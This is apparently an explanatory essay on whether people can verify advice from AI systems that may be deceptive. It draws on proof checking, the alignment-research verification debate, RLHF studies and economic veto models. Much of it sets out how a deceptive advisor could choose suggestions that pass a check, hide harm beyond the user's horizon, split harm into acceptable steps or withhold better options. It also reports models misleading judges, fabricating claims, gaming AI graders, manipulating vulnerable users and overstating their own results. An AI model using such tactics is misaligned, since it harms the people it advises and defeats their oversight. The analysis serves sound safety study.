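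Readers can also overestimate what a certificate covers. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The false proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0 instead of 1. When they asked for the argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and returned a valid proof. Someone checking the original argument would have learned nothing about it from the certificate, and might well have concluded that it was correct.

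Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. At one point the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the Lean version needs five, so the Lean version proves a weaker bound by a different route. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they do not claim that the paper is wrong. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Either way, a user can rely on the theorem, but the Lean check does not cover the paper's four-derivative bound or any work that depends on it.

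Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities of ordinary mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program ever stops, which no algorithm can do. This result is about all possible texts, so people can still settle what a particular statement means, just as they can see that many particular programs will stop.

The kernel is software and may have bugs. Past bugs have allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining weaknesses to "prove" something false, though he saw no sign that this was happening. Running several independent checkers, as the Lean groups did with the Riemann proof, forces a forger to find a flaw in each one.

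### When the checker is wrong

A check can also fail because the person doing it makes a mistake. *TheoPhysEval* (Ramesh Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics calculations from experts in each field and compared AI agents' answers with the experts' own. GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have got several wrong, but closer examination found subtle errors in the experts' solutions to all but one of these. Once the experts corrected these errors, the model's answers matched theirs. Its final score with internet access was 49 out of 50.

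A user's check sometimes rejects good advice, and these false rejections become a larger share of all rejections as the advisor improves. Suppose an expert is wrong on 6% of questions and an honest AI on 2%, and they never err on the same question. The expert is then wrong in three out of four disagreements, so a user who always sides with the expert rejects three correct AI answers for every wrong one.

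When a user and the AI disagree, looking for the error is better than always siding with the AI, which would be blanket trust. The physicists did this, and the experts could recognise their mistakes once they looked again. If the advisor may be deceptive, the user can ask it exactly which step of their work is wrong and then check only that step. Agreement also deserves some suspicion, because both answers may be wrong and few people re-examine an answer that matches their own.

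The physics problems also show that checking an answer isn't always easier than producing it. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, while GPT-6 Astra solved them for under $3 each on average. If the user can only check an answer by repeating the calculation by hand, the expert's time costs far more than the answer did. Ramesh Chandra and colleagues could grade the models automatically because experts had already solved the problems.

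Research reports are harder to check than numerical answers, because the report is often the main evidence of what its author did. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents tried to invent a method for training AI models that was as good as a recent human method they had not seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents' write-ups overstated their results. The evaluators could measure each method and compare it with a known result, but a reader with only the write-up would have had to repeat expensive experiments to discover the exaggeration.

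In another experiment, agents spent six days on the central question of each of two unpublished AI papers, and the human authors reviewed the results. They rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. One reviewer found the prose so dense and hedged that it often obscured what the agents had done. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the researchers' account, reports that the team spent over a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs to understand the outcome.

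The reviewers could tell that the papers were bad, which is encouraging. But they had spent months on the same questions, so they had already done most of the work that evaluation is supposed to save. They also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Nobody had built these agents to deceive, so the experiment does not show whether the reviewers would have caught a well-written paper with one deliberate flaw.

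### The dispute over AI help with alignment research

Many AI companies plan to have AI systems do much of the research on making AI safe. Their staff would then take advice on making AI systems trustworthy from systems they do not fully trust. People have disagreed for years about whether the staff could judge that advice, and the two sides often have different kinds of output in mind.

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluation is easier than generation in most fields. It is easier to compare smartphones than to build one, and a reviewer can assess a paper in hours that took months to write. People could therefore get useful alignment research from an AI by evaluating its work, even if they could not have produced it themselves.

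His examples involve outputs whose faults people tend to discover. A phone buyer benefits from earlier buyers' complaints and can return a bad phone. Reviewers miss many errors, but other scientists may find them later. In most of these cases the maker also has little reason to plant a fault that stays hidden until it does the most harm. The principle is much less convincing if a hostile expert designed the product to pass inspection and the buyer can use it only once.

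Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that no AI output is both powerful enough to save the world from dangerous AI and safe for people to use after checking it. He argued that such a plan would have to rely on things the AI knows and people don't, so people couldn't foresee its consequences by reading it, just as a weak chess player can't see what a grandmaster's move will lead to.

Yudkowsky's argument is strong for a plan that acts directly on the world and can't be undone, such as the design of a new organism, but weaker as a claim about all powerful outputs. A proof may rest on ideas no human has had and still pass a mechanical check, as the Unique Games proof did. Yudkowsky could reply that a theorem doesn't save the world, which has been true so far.

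Paul Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that Yudkowsky's claim was probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because verification is much easier than generation in almost every field of research and development. Christiano had in mind contributions to research, which people can discuss, test and build on, while Yudkowsky had in mind one decisive act. Experience in research and development is good evidence about ordinary errors, but weaker evidence about sabotage by someone far more skilled than the reviewers, because scientists have seen little of it.

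In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth disputed the general principle that checking is easier than producing. He argued that people infer it from problems such as solving equations, which computer scientists study because their solutions are easy to verify. His counterexample was the task of writing a computer program that eventually stops. This is easy, but no method can decide for every program whether it will stop.

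The counterexample is correct, but it assumes that the user has to judge every program they receive. A user could instead require each program to come with a proof that it stops, and reject the rest. This makes the task safe again, but it also means rejecting some good programs that have no proof short enough to check. For alignment research, the practical question is how much of its value would remain under a similar requirement.

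A 2025 essay, *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, uses "garbage-in, garbage-out" to sum up Yudkowsky and Wentworth's worry that people who don't know how to do the research will reward an AI for repeating their mistakes. The essay proposes that developers judge how an AI forms its beliefs instead of whether they agree with its conclusions. For example, they could withhold everything written after 2020 and see whether the AI makes superhuman forecasts or rediscovers later results. If it does, they would rely on it for questions they can't grade.

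This means judging the advisor on easy questions and trusting it on hard ones. The essay concedes that the plan clearly fails if the AI is seriously misaligned and only pretends to seek the truth. The plan therefore addresses the problem of a sincere advisor that learns bad habits from its graders, but a hostile advisor could pass all of the plan's tests.

In the discussion below the essay, one critic says "slop" means work that is subtly bad and hard to tell from good work, rather than plainly bad. This critic finds that detecting and fixing a language model's mistakes in mathematics or unusual algorithms can take longer than doing the job from scratch. Another commenter points out that a scheming model could do well on average and still behave very badly in a few chosen places.

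OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). But TechRadar's report on the same figures, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), notes that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that need substantial human correction.

The best recent evidence for optimism about checking comes from mathematics. *New Math from OpenAI* argues that the verification behind OpenAI's proofs must be fairly good, since many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and few have. That inference works only when outputs are public and anyone who finds an error can demonstrate it. The same post also has a section headed "Verification or Evaluation Is Not Always Easier Than Generation".

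Some outputs of alignment research are easier to check than others. A new tool for running experiments is fairly easy to test on known cases, at least for ordinary faults. If an AI claims that a certain input makes a model misbehave, anyone with access to the model can try the input. A claim that a model will never misbehave is much harder to check, because no number of trials can confirm it and there is no agreed formal definition of "misbehave" on which to base a proof. Having two advisors argue against each other might make such claims easier to judge, but someone still has to judge the argument.

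The optimists' case is therefore strong for tools, experiments and demonstrated flaws, while Yudkowsky's objection applies most directly to the claim that a powerful system is safe to use. A commenter on the 2025 essay similarly distinguishes speeding up research from handing it over. The commenter guesses that an AI that does week-long programming tasks but has no interesting ideas could make safety work five to ten times faster. People could still check each piece of such help before accepting it. Handing the research over means accepting the AI's conclusions without being able to check them. This blanket trust requires good evidence about the advisor itself.

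## How harmful advice passes a check

A check that catches nearly all ordinary mistakes can still fail almost every time against an advisor that chooses its suggestions to get past it. Suppose a deceptive advisor has 1,000 harmful suggestions to choose from, and the user's check would catch 99% of them, leaving about 10 that pass. An advisor that can't tell which ones pass has to pick at random and succeeds 1% of the time, while one that can predict the check's results offers one of those 10 and almost always succeeds. The check's accuracy on random errors is 99% in both cases, so it is a poor guide to how well the check works against a deceptive advisor.

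Improving the check helps less than one might expect. If it caught 99.9% of a thousand harmful suggestions, about one would still pass, and the advisor needs only one. The user is safe only if no harmful suggestion passes or if the advisor can't find one that does. This is why the soundness of an interactive proof has to hold whatever the prover does.

The advisor doesn't have to predict the check very well either. Suppose it picks out 9 of the 10 suggestions that would pass, but also 5% of the 990 that wouldn't. If it offers one of these 59 or so at random, it succeeds about 15% of the time, 15 times as often as an advisor that knows nothing about how the check works.

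In the earlier example, where good advice gains 10, bad advice loses 20 and half of the honest suggestions pass, a check that lets through 1% of harmful suggestions makes filtering better than ignoring the advisor whenever the chance of honesty is above about 4%. But if a deceptive advisor can predict the check, nearly all of its suggestions pass, and passing becomes evidence of deception. Filtering then lets through almost all of the harmful advice and rejects half of the good advice, so the user would do better to trust everything or ignore everything. The suggestions that fail would be the safe ones, at least until the advisor realised that the user was treating them that way.

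The check may still limit how much harm the accepted suggestions do. A player who correctly reads three moves ahead won't lose a queen within three moves, however well the advisor predicts what the player will see. If the harmful suggestions that pass are milder than those that fail, the check reduces L even when it no longer reduces d.

### Retries, and checks the advisor cannot foresee

An advisor that can't predict what the check will accept can keep making harmful suggestions until one passes. If each suggestion has an independent 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 10% after ten tries and 63% after a hundred.

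Training an AI system involves far more tries than that. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with another AI model as the only judge of its answers. Each run produced 76,800 answers. For each of several kinds of worthless answer, Lyu and colleagues multiplied how often the untrained model gave it by how often the judge accepted it. The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the main runs, and in all 12 it began with the kind that had the highest product.

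The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to whether the model would learn to exploit it. Of two related judges, one scored 97.9% on ordinary answers and the other 93.3%. On hard problems, the model learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one run. The model hardly ever produced the worthless answers by itself, so Lyu and colleagues had to plant them in its earlier training. Without this, it exploited nothing. The experiment therefore shows that a flaw does no harm until a model tries it, but it doesn't show how quickly a stronger model would find the flaws unaided.

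The user could limit retries by hearing only one suggestion per question and taking the default action if it fails. The user would then miss some good advice, because an honest advisor whose suggestions pass half the time gets one accepted 87.5% of the time with three tries but only 50% with one. However, a pass would be stronger evidence that the advisor is honest. Honest advisors get a suggestion through 50 times as often as deceptive ones that can't predict the check when each has one try, but only about 10 times as often when each has ten.

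The limit doesn't stop an advisor that succeeds on its first try. It is also hard to enforce when many people use the same advisor, because 1,000 users who each allow one try will together accept about 10 harmful suggestions. Every acceptance or rejection also gives the advisor information about the check, and in principle ten such responses are enough to identify one check among 1,024 possibilities.

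The user can also make the check harder to predict, for example by choosing what to test at random after the advisor has committed to its advice. Suppose the advisor submits a 100-page plan and the user examines ten random pages closely enough to catch every flaw on them. If ten pages contain flaws, the user has about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one. If the plan has only one flaw, the chance is one in ten. Random tests are therefore likely to miss a single well-placed flaw, though they are good at catching widespread ones. Interactive proofs avoid this weakness because one false answer forces the prover to give more false answers later, but a plan for a factory or a medical treatment rarely has that structure.

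### Harm beyond the user's horizon

The easiest way to get a harmful suggestion accepted is often to put the harm where the user doesn't look. A chess player who looks three moves ahead will accept a suggestion that leads into a trap on the fourth, so the advisor only has to see a little further than the player does. Looking further soon becomes impractical for the player. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so looking ahead one more move for each side means considering about 900 times as many lines of play.

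Miller and colleagues expect a deceptive advisor to steer the game towards positions with tempting bad moves. The sabotage would then begin before the bad move, with suggestions that might be sound in themselves. A player who later reviewed the game to find the mistake might notice only the bad move.

Harm can also lie outside the conditions that the user tests. In another of their examples, the user tries to design the cheapest bridge that will stand up to a certain stress in a physics simulation, and a deceptive advisor suggests changes that look like improvements but add a hidden flaw. If the user tries out a few loads before settling on the design, the flaw only has to stay hidden under those loads. Adding more tests helps, but the advisor gains from knowing which ones the user will run. (An advisor can also do harm by withholding better options, which no test of its actual suggestions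 would reveal.)

Delayed results also make it harder to learn from mistakes. If the results of a decision take a year to appear and the user takes advice every week, the user may accept fifty more suggestions before seeing the first bad result. By then it may be hard to tell which suggestion caused it.

### Acceptable steps with a harmful sum

A user who judges suggestions one at a time can accept every step of a plan that they would have rejected as a whole. Suppose an investor can't detect losses smaller than 2%, and each suggestion loses 1% of the remaining money. After 70 suggestions, about half of the money is gone, even though the check worked as designed each time.

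The investor can catch this kind of loss by occasionally comparing the total with what the default actions would have produced. Harm is harder to catch when the steps are harmless until they combine. In chess, a player might have a good reason to advance each of the three pawns in front of the king, but advancing all three can leave the king exposed. Checking combinations quickly becomes a large task, because a hundred accepted suggestions contain 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

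Armstrong and O'Rourke discuss this problem for an oracle that may choose only from a list of safe answers. Suppose people are confident that no 5-bit message can be dangerous, but they need a 10-bit answer, which has 1,024 possible values. They might ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second. The combined answer may be dangerous even though each half is safe, and if both oracles gain from a dangerous message, each can supply its part.

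Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest rewarding an oracle only for its next answer, so that it gains nothing by using that answer to set up later ones. They also recommend splitting a question only if the user can verify each part before asking for the next. Many questions can't be split that way. Half of a bridge design or chess plan may be neither right nor wrong on its own, and the user can judge it only together with the rest. The reward rule also assumes that the developers control what the oracle is trying to achieve.

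### Systems trained to look right

Harmful advice can pass a check even when the advisor doesn't want to deceive. Developers often train AI systems with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training adjusts the system to produce answers with high predicted ratings. This reinforces whatever wins approval, including wrong answers that look right. Over thousands of rounds, training can therefore select answers that get past the raters' check, just as a scheming advisor would.

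An early experiment seemed to show this happening with real people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Then 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The judges did not know whether an output came from before or after the training. For the questions, the researchers tried rewards from a model that imitated people's judgements of this task and from one based on general preferences between chatbots.

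| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task judgements | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely raised the share of correct outputs. The judges spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they had not become lazier. They wrote their own tests, which the training had never used, yet some wrong programs passed all of them. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the judges' first test. The training had rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, and the judges' tests were simple too, so they were predictable even though they were new to the model. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the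 models' wrong outputs misled people far less often.

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later found serious faults in the code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). In the question task, the training software cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered. The model that supplied the reward was never given the passage, so it could reward only arguments that sounded good. The researchers repeated the training in one of the three settings with the full passages, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign that the model was exploiting the reward.

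The critics did not repeat the study with human judges or rerun the programming task. They found milder faults in that task and would be somewhat surprised if these explained most of the effect. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of their critique on LessWrong, includes a reply from the original team, which stands by its claim. The team argues that cutting long texts is common in training, and that withholding the passage simulates judges who have no time to read it.

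The critique is convincing about ordinary training, because a competent developer would try to give the model enough information to answer. But the faulty version still shows what can happen when the system can't find the right answer and the judge can't see the evidence. Many people who ask for advice can't see the evidence either. Lyu and colleagues' results fit this reading, since their model exploited its judges only on hard problems, where honest attempts rarely earned a reward.

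### What later experiments found

Approval is especially misleading when people give it before they see the consequences. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one shopping assistant on ratings that simulated customers gave right after the conversation, and another on ratings they gave after seeing a simulated result of their purchase. They then tested both on 200 people, who at first rated the assistants almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. After learning whether the product met their needs, participants rated the first assistant 2.65 and the second 3.71, and the regret rates were 64% and 23%.

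The experiment also scored each customer's actual outcome as 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an unsuitable product, and up to 1 for buying a suitable one, depending on its price. Customers of the first assistant averaged −0.16, worse than if they had bought nothing, while customers of the second averaged 0.43. Showing raters the outcome is therefore a promising remedy. Even an inaccurate simulation removes the incentive to mislead, as long as nothing the assistant tells the customer can affect the simulation. But harm that the simulation doesn't cover still goes unpenalized, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex, multi-stage processes may need something more elaborate.

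*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how approval training changed the claims such an assistant made. When the product information did not mention a feature that the customer wanted, the assistant claimed that the product had it 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% afterwards. When the information showed that the feature was missing, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The model's answers to multiple-choice questions suggest that these increases came more from failing to report the facts than from confusion about them.

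A newer experiment suggests that a more sceptical listener can lead an advisor to make more false claims. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), small language models played the prosecutor in historical criminal trials and were rewarded almost entirely for how far they raised an AI juror's belief that the defendant should be convicted. A stubborn juror was harder to persuade but did not test the evidence, so training rewarded stronger claims whether or not they were true. With this juror, invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. By the end of training, models trained against a neutral juror used false information in 73% of cases, and those trained against the stubborn juror did so in nearly all cases.

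Some of the fabrications were probably not deliberate. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising their own fabrications when Wei and colleagues asked about them. Further training made them almost perfect at this, but it hardly reduced their use of dishonest or coercive tactics. Penalising those tactics cut them by more than half, but also made the models considerably less persuasive. The juror was another AI model, so the experiment doesn't show how often people would have believed the claims.

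Evidence about false citations is less clear. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared language models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. The rate of fabrication rose from 4.8% to 56.7%, and an evaluator that counted sources without looking them up would have scored the later output higher. But contrary to Naboulsi's prediction, fabrication did not rise most where it was most tempting, and the models may simply have become better at following requests for citations. Naboulsi's answer to whether the reward caused the rise is "possibly, but not proven".

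Researchers also disagree about how much raters encourage agreement for its own sake. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a mathematical account in which training magnifies a preference for agreeable answers only if the ratings already contain it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human ratings and found only a modest preference for validating answers on average, often strongest where the person was right and agreement was appropriate.

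A small average bias is only partly reassuring, because training can lead a model to exploit the cases where the bias is large. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well towards everyone else. At that rate, an auditor would have to sample about 35 users at random to have an even chance of including at least one vulnerable user.

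### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

If an advisor profits from the effect its answers have on readers, one remedy is to reward it only when there are no readers. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this design a counterfactual oracle. It works as follows:

1. The user asks for a number that will become known later, such as a company's profit, and the oracle gives its prediction.
2. With some small probability, an automatic system hides the prediction from everyone. It waits for the true figure and rewards the oracle according to how close the prediction was.
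3. Otherwise, the system shuts the oracle down with no reward, and only then can people read the prediction.

If the score is minus the square of the error, the oracle's best answer is its estimate of the average value in a world where nobody reads the answer. The oracle gains nothing from manipulation, because answers earn a reward only when nobody reads them. The user doesn't have to recognise manipulation, so the skill gap matters much less.

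The restrictions are severe. The user has to specify the question fully, and a machine has to be able to score the answer without being manipulated. If the question is whether a treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment whenever the system hides the answer. The user also can't ask a second oracle the same question after the first answer is hidden. Otherwise, the first oracle's prediction could take into account people reading the second one's answer, and would no longer describe a world in which nobody had advice.

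Publishing an honest prediction can make it wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a simple program to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies, and assumed that published predictions influence customers and investors. A company that would have made 6 without a prediction made 7.8 after the program published a prediction of 6. The program's error fell to zero when its predictions were hidden, but not when they were published. The design therefore works better for questions such as next month's rainfall, where the answer doesn't depend on what people believe, than for questions about markets or elections.

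It also can't produce a design or a strategy unless a machine can score it without a person reading it. It protects the user only if the reward determines how the oracle behaves. An oracle that had acquired a different goal in training could give up the reward and write answers aimed at its readers.

### What makes deception difficult

Besides playing chess, a deceptive advisor has to predict how the user will judge its moves. This may become easier as models of human behaviour improve. Miller and colleagues mention a version of AlphaZero, adapted to predict human moves, that has had some success at predicting serious mistakes.

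The advisor can also be caught after the user has accepted a bad suggestion. In chess, the opponent may miss the winning reply, and the player may then notice the danger and stop listening to the advisor. This risk is greatest for plans with many steps. Suppose the check catches 20% of harmful steps, independently, and the user ignores the advisor after catching one. A plan that needs one harmful step passes the check 80% of the time, but a plan that needs ten passes about 11% of the time.

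Such a strict rule can make the user dismiss honest advisors if their suggestions sometimes look like sabotage. If the user wrongly takes 5% of honest suggestions for sabotage, an honest advisor has a 40% chance of being dismissed within ten suggestions. A more forgiving user keeps more honest advisors but gives deceptive ones more chances to do harm.

Good advice given as cover may also help the user enough to win. This risk to the advisor's plan depends on when it gives the good advice. Strong moves at random moments helped White only a little in Keren's experiment, so an advisor can probably give plenty of sound advice on unimportant decisions without much harm to its plan. The user can make this tactic riskier for the advisor by giving credit only for advice that made a real difference, though a weak player may not be able to tell which advice did.

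## What the advisor gains by choosing what to propose

Suppose the user's check passes every suggestion that is better than the default action and blocks every one that is worse. The user then can't end up worse off than without an advisor, but may not end up much better off either, because the advisor can choose suggestions that are only just good enough to pass.

In a simple example, the possible decisions lie on a line, with the default at 0, the user's ideal at 3 and the advisor's ideal at 10. Each wants a decision as close as possible to their own ideal. The user will accept anything from 0 to 6, since 6 is as far from 3 as 0 is. The advisor therefore proposes 6, or slightly less. The user accepts and gains little or nothing, while the advisor has moved the decision more than halfway to its own ideal.

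If the default is 2 instead, the user accepts only decisions from 2 to 4, so the advisor can get at most 4. If the default is −2, the advisor can get 8. A better default limits the advisor's power, so improving the default is worthwhile even if the user never carries it out. When the default moves from 0 to 2, the final decision is 1 away from the user's ideal instead of 3.

This model comes from *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978), which considers officials who want large budgets but need voters' approval. In one example, a highway department wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will agree to spend on a new one, though the best size for the new bridge may have nothing to do with the state of the old one. Voters may even be better off if officials can levy some tax without asking them, because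 voters can then reject a proposal and still have some service.

Before 1987, an Oregon school district whose voters rejected its budget often had to fall back on very low spending or none. From 1987 through 1990, a district could spend at least as much as the year before even if voters rejected its budget. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this guarantee sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

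A good default protects a group less reliably than it protects one person. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) studied a proposer who can make a series of proposals, each of which would replace whatever the voters last approved. Under conditions that hold in many settings, the proposer gets its favourite outcome whatever the starting default, even if voters anticipate later proposals.

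A majority of short-sighted voters can approve every step of a process that leaves them all worse off. Suppose three colleagues hold 30 each. The proposer offers 35 each to Ann and Bob and nothing to Cat, and keeps 20. Next it offers Ann 40, Cat 5 and Bob nothing, then Bob 5, Cat 10 and Ann nothing. Two of the three gain each time, but after three votes the proposer has 75 of the 90. A company board taking advice from an AI system might be made worse off in this way, but a single user with stable preferences can't be, because each suggestion they accept has to be at least as good as the last.

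### Advice the user never hears

The advisor's power in these examples comes from withholding options. The user would have accepted 3, but the advisor never offered it. If the default were 5, the user would prefer anything between 1 and 5, and the advisor would propose nothing.

A deceptive chess advisor can do the same by suggesting a move that wins a pawn when another would force checkmate, or by keeping quiet when the player's default move would lose the queen. Every suggestion is sound, and the player does no worse than they would have alone.

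An advisor's omissions can still leave the user worse off than having no advisor if the user treats silence as approval. A player who normally spends five minutes looking for dangers may spend only one if they assume the program would have warned them, which makes their default move worse. Miller and colleagues propose making the player commit to a move before hearing the advice, but this helps only if the player chooses that move as carefully as they would alone.

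The user could also insist on a large improvement. In the line example, if the user could commit to rejecting anything outside the range from 2 to 4, the advisor would have to propose 4 instead of 6. But the user would be tempted to accept an offer of 5, since rejecting it means getting 0. The rule also blocks honest advisors who have found only a small improvement, so it makes more sense when the user has reason to think much better options exist.

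An advisor that doesn't know what the user will accept has to be more generous. Suppose the user's ideal is equally likely to be 3 or 5, and the advisor values each step towards 10 equally. The user accepts 10 only if the ideal is 5, so proposing 10 gives the advisor 5 on average. The advisor does better by proposing 6, which the user accepts either way. As a result, a user whose ideal is 5 gets 6 instead of 10.

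In *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2021) let the proposer offer a menu of options. They found that under reasonable conditions the proposer's best choice is to offer everything between the default and its own ideal, so the user often gets exactly what they want. The proposer offers less if it thinks the user's preferences are probably close to its own. Users therefore have some reason not to tell an advisor how little would satisfy them, although an honest advisor needs to know what they want.

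### When only the advisor knows what is best

So far the user has known which decision is best, but more often the user needs advice because they don't know. Economists have studied this case mainly with advisors that are biased but not hostile, such as a manager who knows what a project needs but always wants a bit more.

Suppose the right amount to spend on a project is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The manager knows the amount but always wants to spend 20 more. If the boss listens to the manager and then decides, the boss will try to correct for the exaggeration, and the manager will exaggerate more to make up for that. At best, the boss will learn only whether the right amount is below or above 10.

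*Veto-Based Delegation* (Mylovanov, 2004) analysed a better arrangement. The manager proposes an amount, and the boss either approves or vetoes it. After a veto, the project gets a default amount fixed in advance. Here the best default is 80. The manager proposes the right amount plus 20, up to a maximum of 80, and the boss approves. If the manager proposes 50, the boss can infer that the right amount is 30 but still approves, because approving means overspending by 20, while a veto would mean overspending by 50.

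| Arrangement | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|
| Ignore the manager and spend 50 | 29 |
| Listen, then decide freely | 25 |
| Let the manager decide | 20 |
| Approve or veto, with a default of 80 | 17 |

Mylovanov proved that if the advisor's bias always points the same way, a veto with a well-chosen default can achieve any result the user could get by committing to a fixed rule in advance, including the best one. The proof doesn't cover payments or rules that use chance. The best default in this model is the most extreme decision the user is willing to allow. Suppose the advisor proposes 60, which reveals that the right amount is 40. A less extreme default of 50 would tempt the user to veto the proposal and get 50, which is closer to 40, and the advisor would then stop revealing the right amount.

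The boss must therefore keep the power to set the default but give up almost every other way to change the manager's proposals. After hearing a proposal of 50, the boss knows that 30 is right and would like to spend 30. If the manager expects that, the arrangement fails. Even with the boss's power limited, it can still fail, because the same rules usually allow several patterns of behaviour and the two sides have to settle on the good one.

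### When the user has some evidence too

A user with a check usually has some evidence of their own about whether a suggestion is good. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) studies this situation with a project that is either good or bad and an advisor biased towards accepting it. If the user has no evidence and the bias is small, asking for advice and handing over the decision have the same result. If the bias is large, the user may do best to ignore the advice, and handing over the decision would be worse.

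The comparison changes when the advisor and the user both have imperfect evidence. In one of the paper's examples, the advisor values accepting a good project 1.8 times as much as the user does. The scores below compare the arrangements on a scale from 0 (rejecting everything) to 100 (accepting every good project and no bad ones).

| Who decides | Result for the user |
|---|---|
| The advisor alone | 46 |
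| The user alone | 50 |
| Both must approve | 57 |
| The user, after hearing a yes or no | 59 |
| The same, with the user's standards fixed in advance | 61 |

In the fourth arrangement, the user rejects the project if their own evidence is weak, accepts it if the evidence is very strong, and follows the advisor in between. The user would get the same result by letting the advisor decide only the unclear cases. Garfagnini and colleagues show that hearing advice is strictly better than handing over those decisions if the advisor can say more than yes or no.

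Requiring both to approve is the closest of these rules to selective trust, because a suggestion goes ahead only if the advisor makes it and the user's evidence supports it. This rule does slightly worse, partly because the advisor becomes less careful. The advisor's approval matters only when the user also approves, so the advisor can rely on the user to stop some of the bad projects. If the strength of the advisor's evidence runs from 0 to 1, the advisor recommends projects when its evidence is above about 0.19 under this rule, compared with 0.25 when the user decides after hearing the advisor. A user who measured an advisor's quality before introducing a check could therefore overestimate how good its later suggestions will be.

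The user can raise the advisor's standard by committing to lower their own. In the example, the user promises to follow the advisor on some projects they would otherwise reject, and to accept some strong ones whatever the advisor says. The advisor's recommendation now matters in cases where the user's evidence is weaker on average, so the advisor raises its cutoff to 0.34. The extra gain is small, and the user has to keep the promise even when their own evidence is against doing so.

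A veto can also be useful because of the suggestions it discourages. The economist Wouter Dessein showed in 2002 that, with a fixed default, letting a biased advisor decide usually beats keeping a veto unless the conflict of interest is extreme. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, found the opposite in a different model. In that model, a veto is better at any feasible level of disagreement if it makes the advisor drop poor projects it would otherwise have carried out, and if such projects are common enough. A company that rejects almost none of the proposals it reviews may therefore still need the review, because most of the benefit would come from poor projects that are never proposed.

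### Paying for checks only where they matter

When checks are expensive, the user can let small suggestions through and check only large ones. *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) studies a budget rule that many companies use. A manager can spend up to a threshold without question, or ask for more and submit to an audit that reveals the right amount.

Suppose the manager who always wants 20 more than the project needs can spend up to 60 without an audit. If the project needs 30, the manager spends 50. If it needs 55, the manager spends 60, because an audit would allow only 55. If it needs 90, the manager asks for an audit and gets 90. The typical error falls to about 14, compared with 17 for the best veto, but the boss pays for an audit in 40% of cases. Audits also limit spending on projects that are never audited, since a manager whose project needs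 50 can no longer get 70 by pretending that it needs more.

Halac and Yared prove that this kind of rule is best if audits are cheap enough and worth using at all, and that auditing everything is never best, however cheap an audit is. A boss who audits every project could instead offer a small amount, say 5, without an audit. Only managers whose projects needed about that much or less would take it, so the boss would save the cost of those audits and overspend by at most 5.

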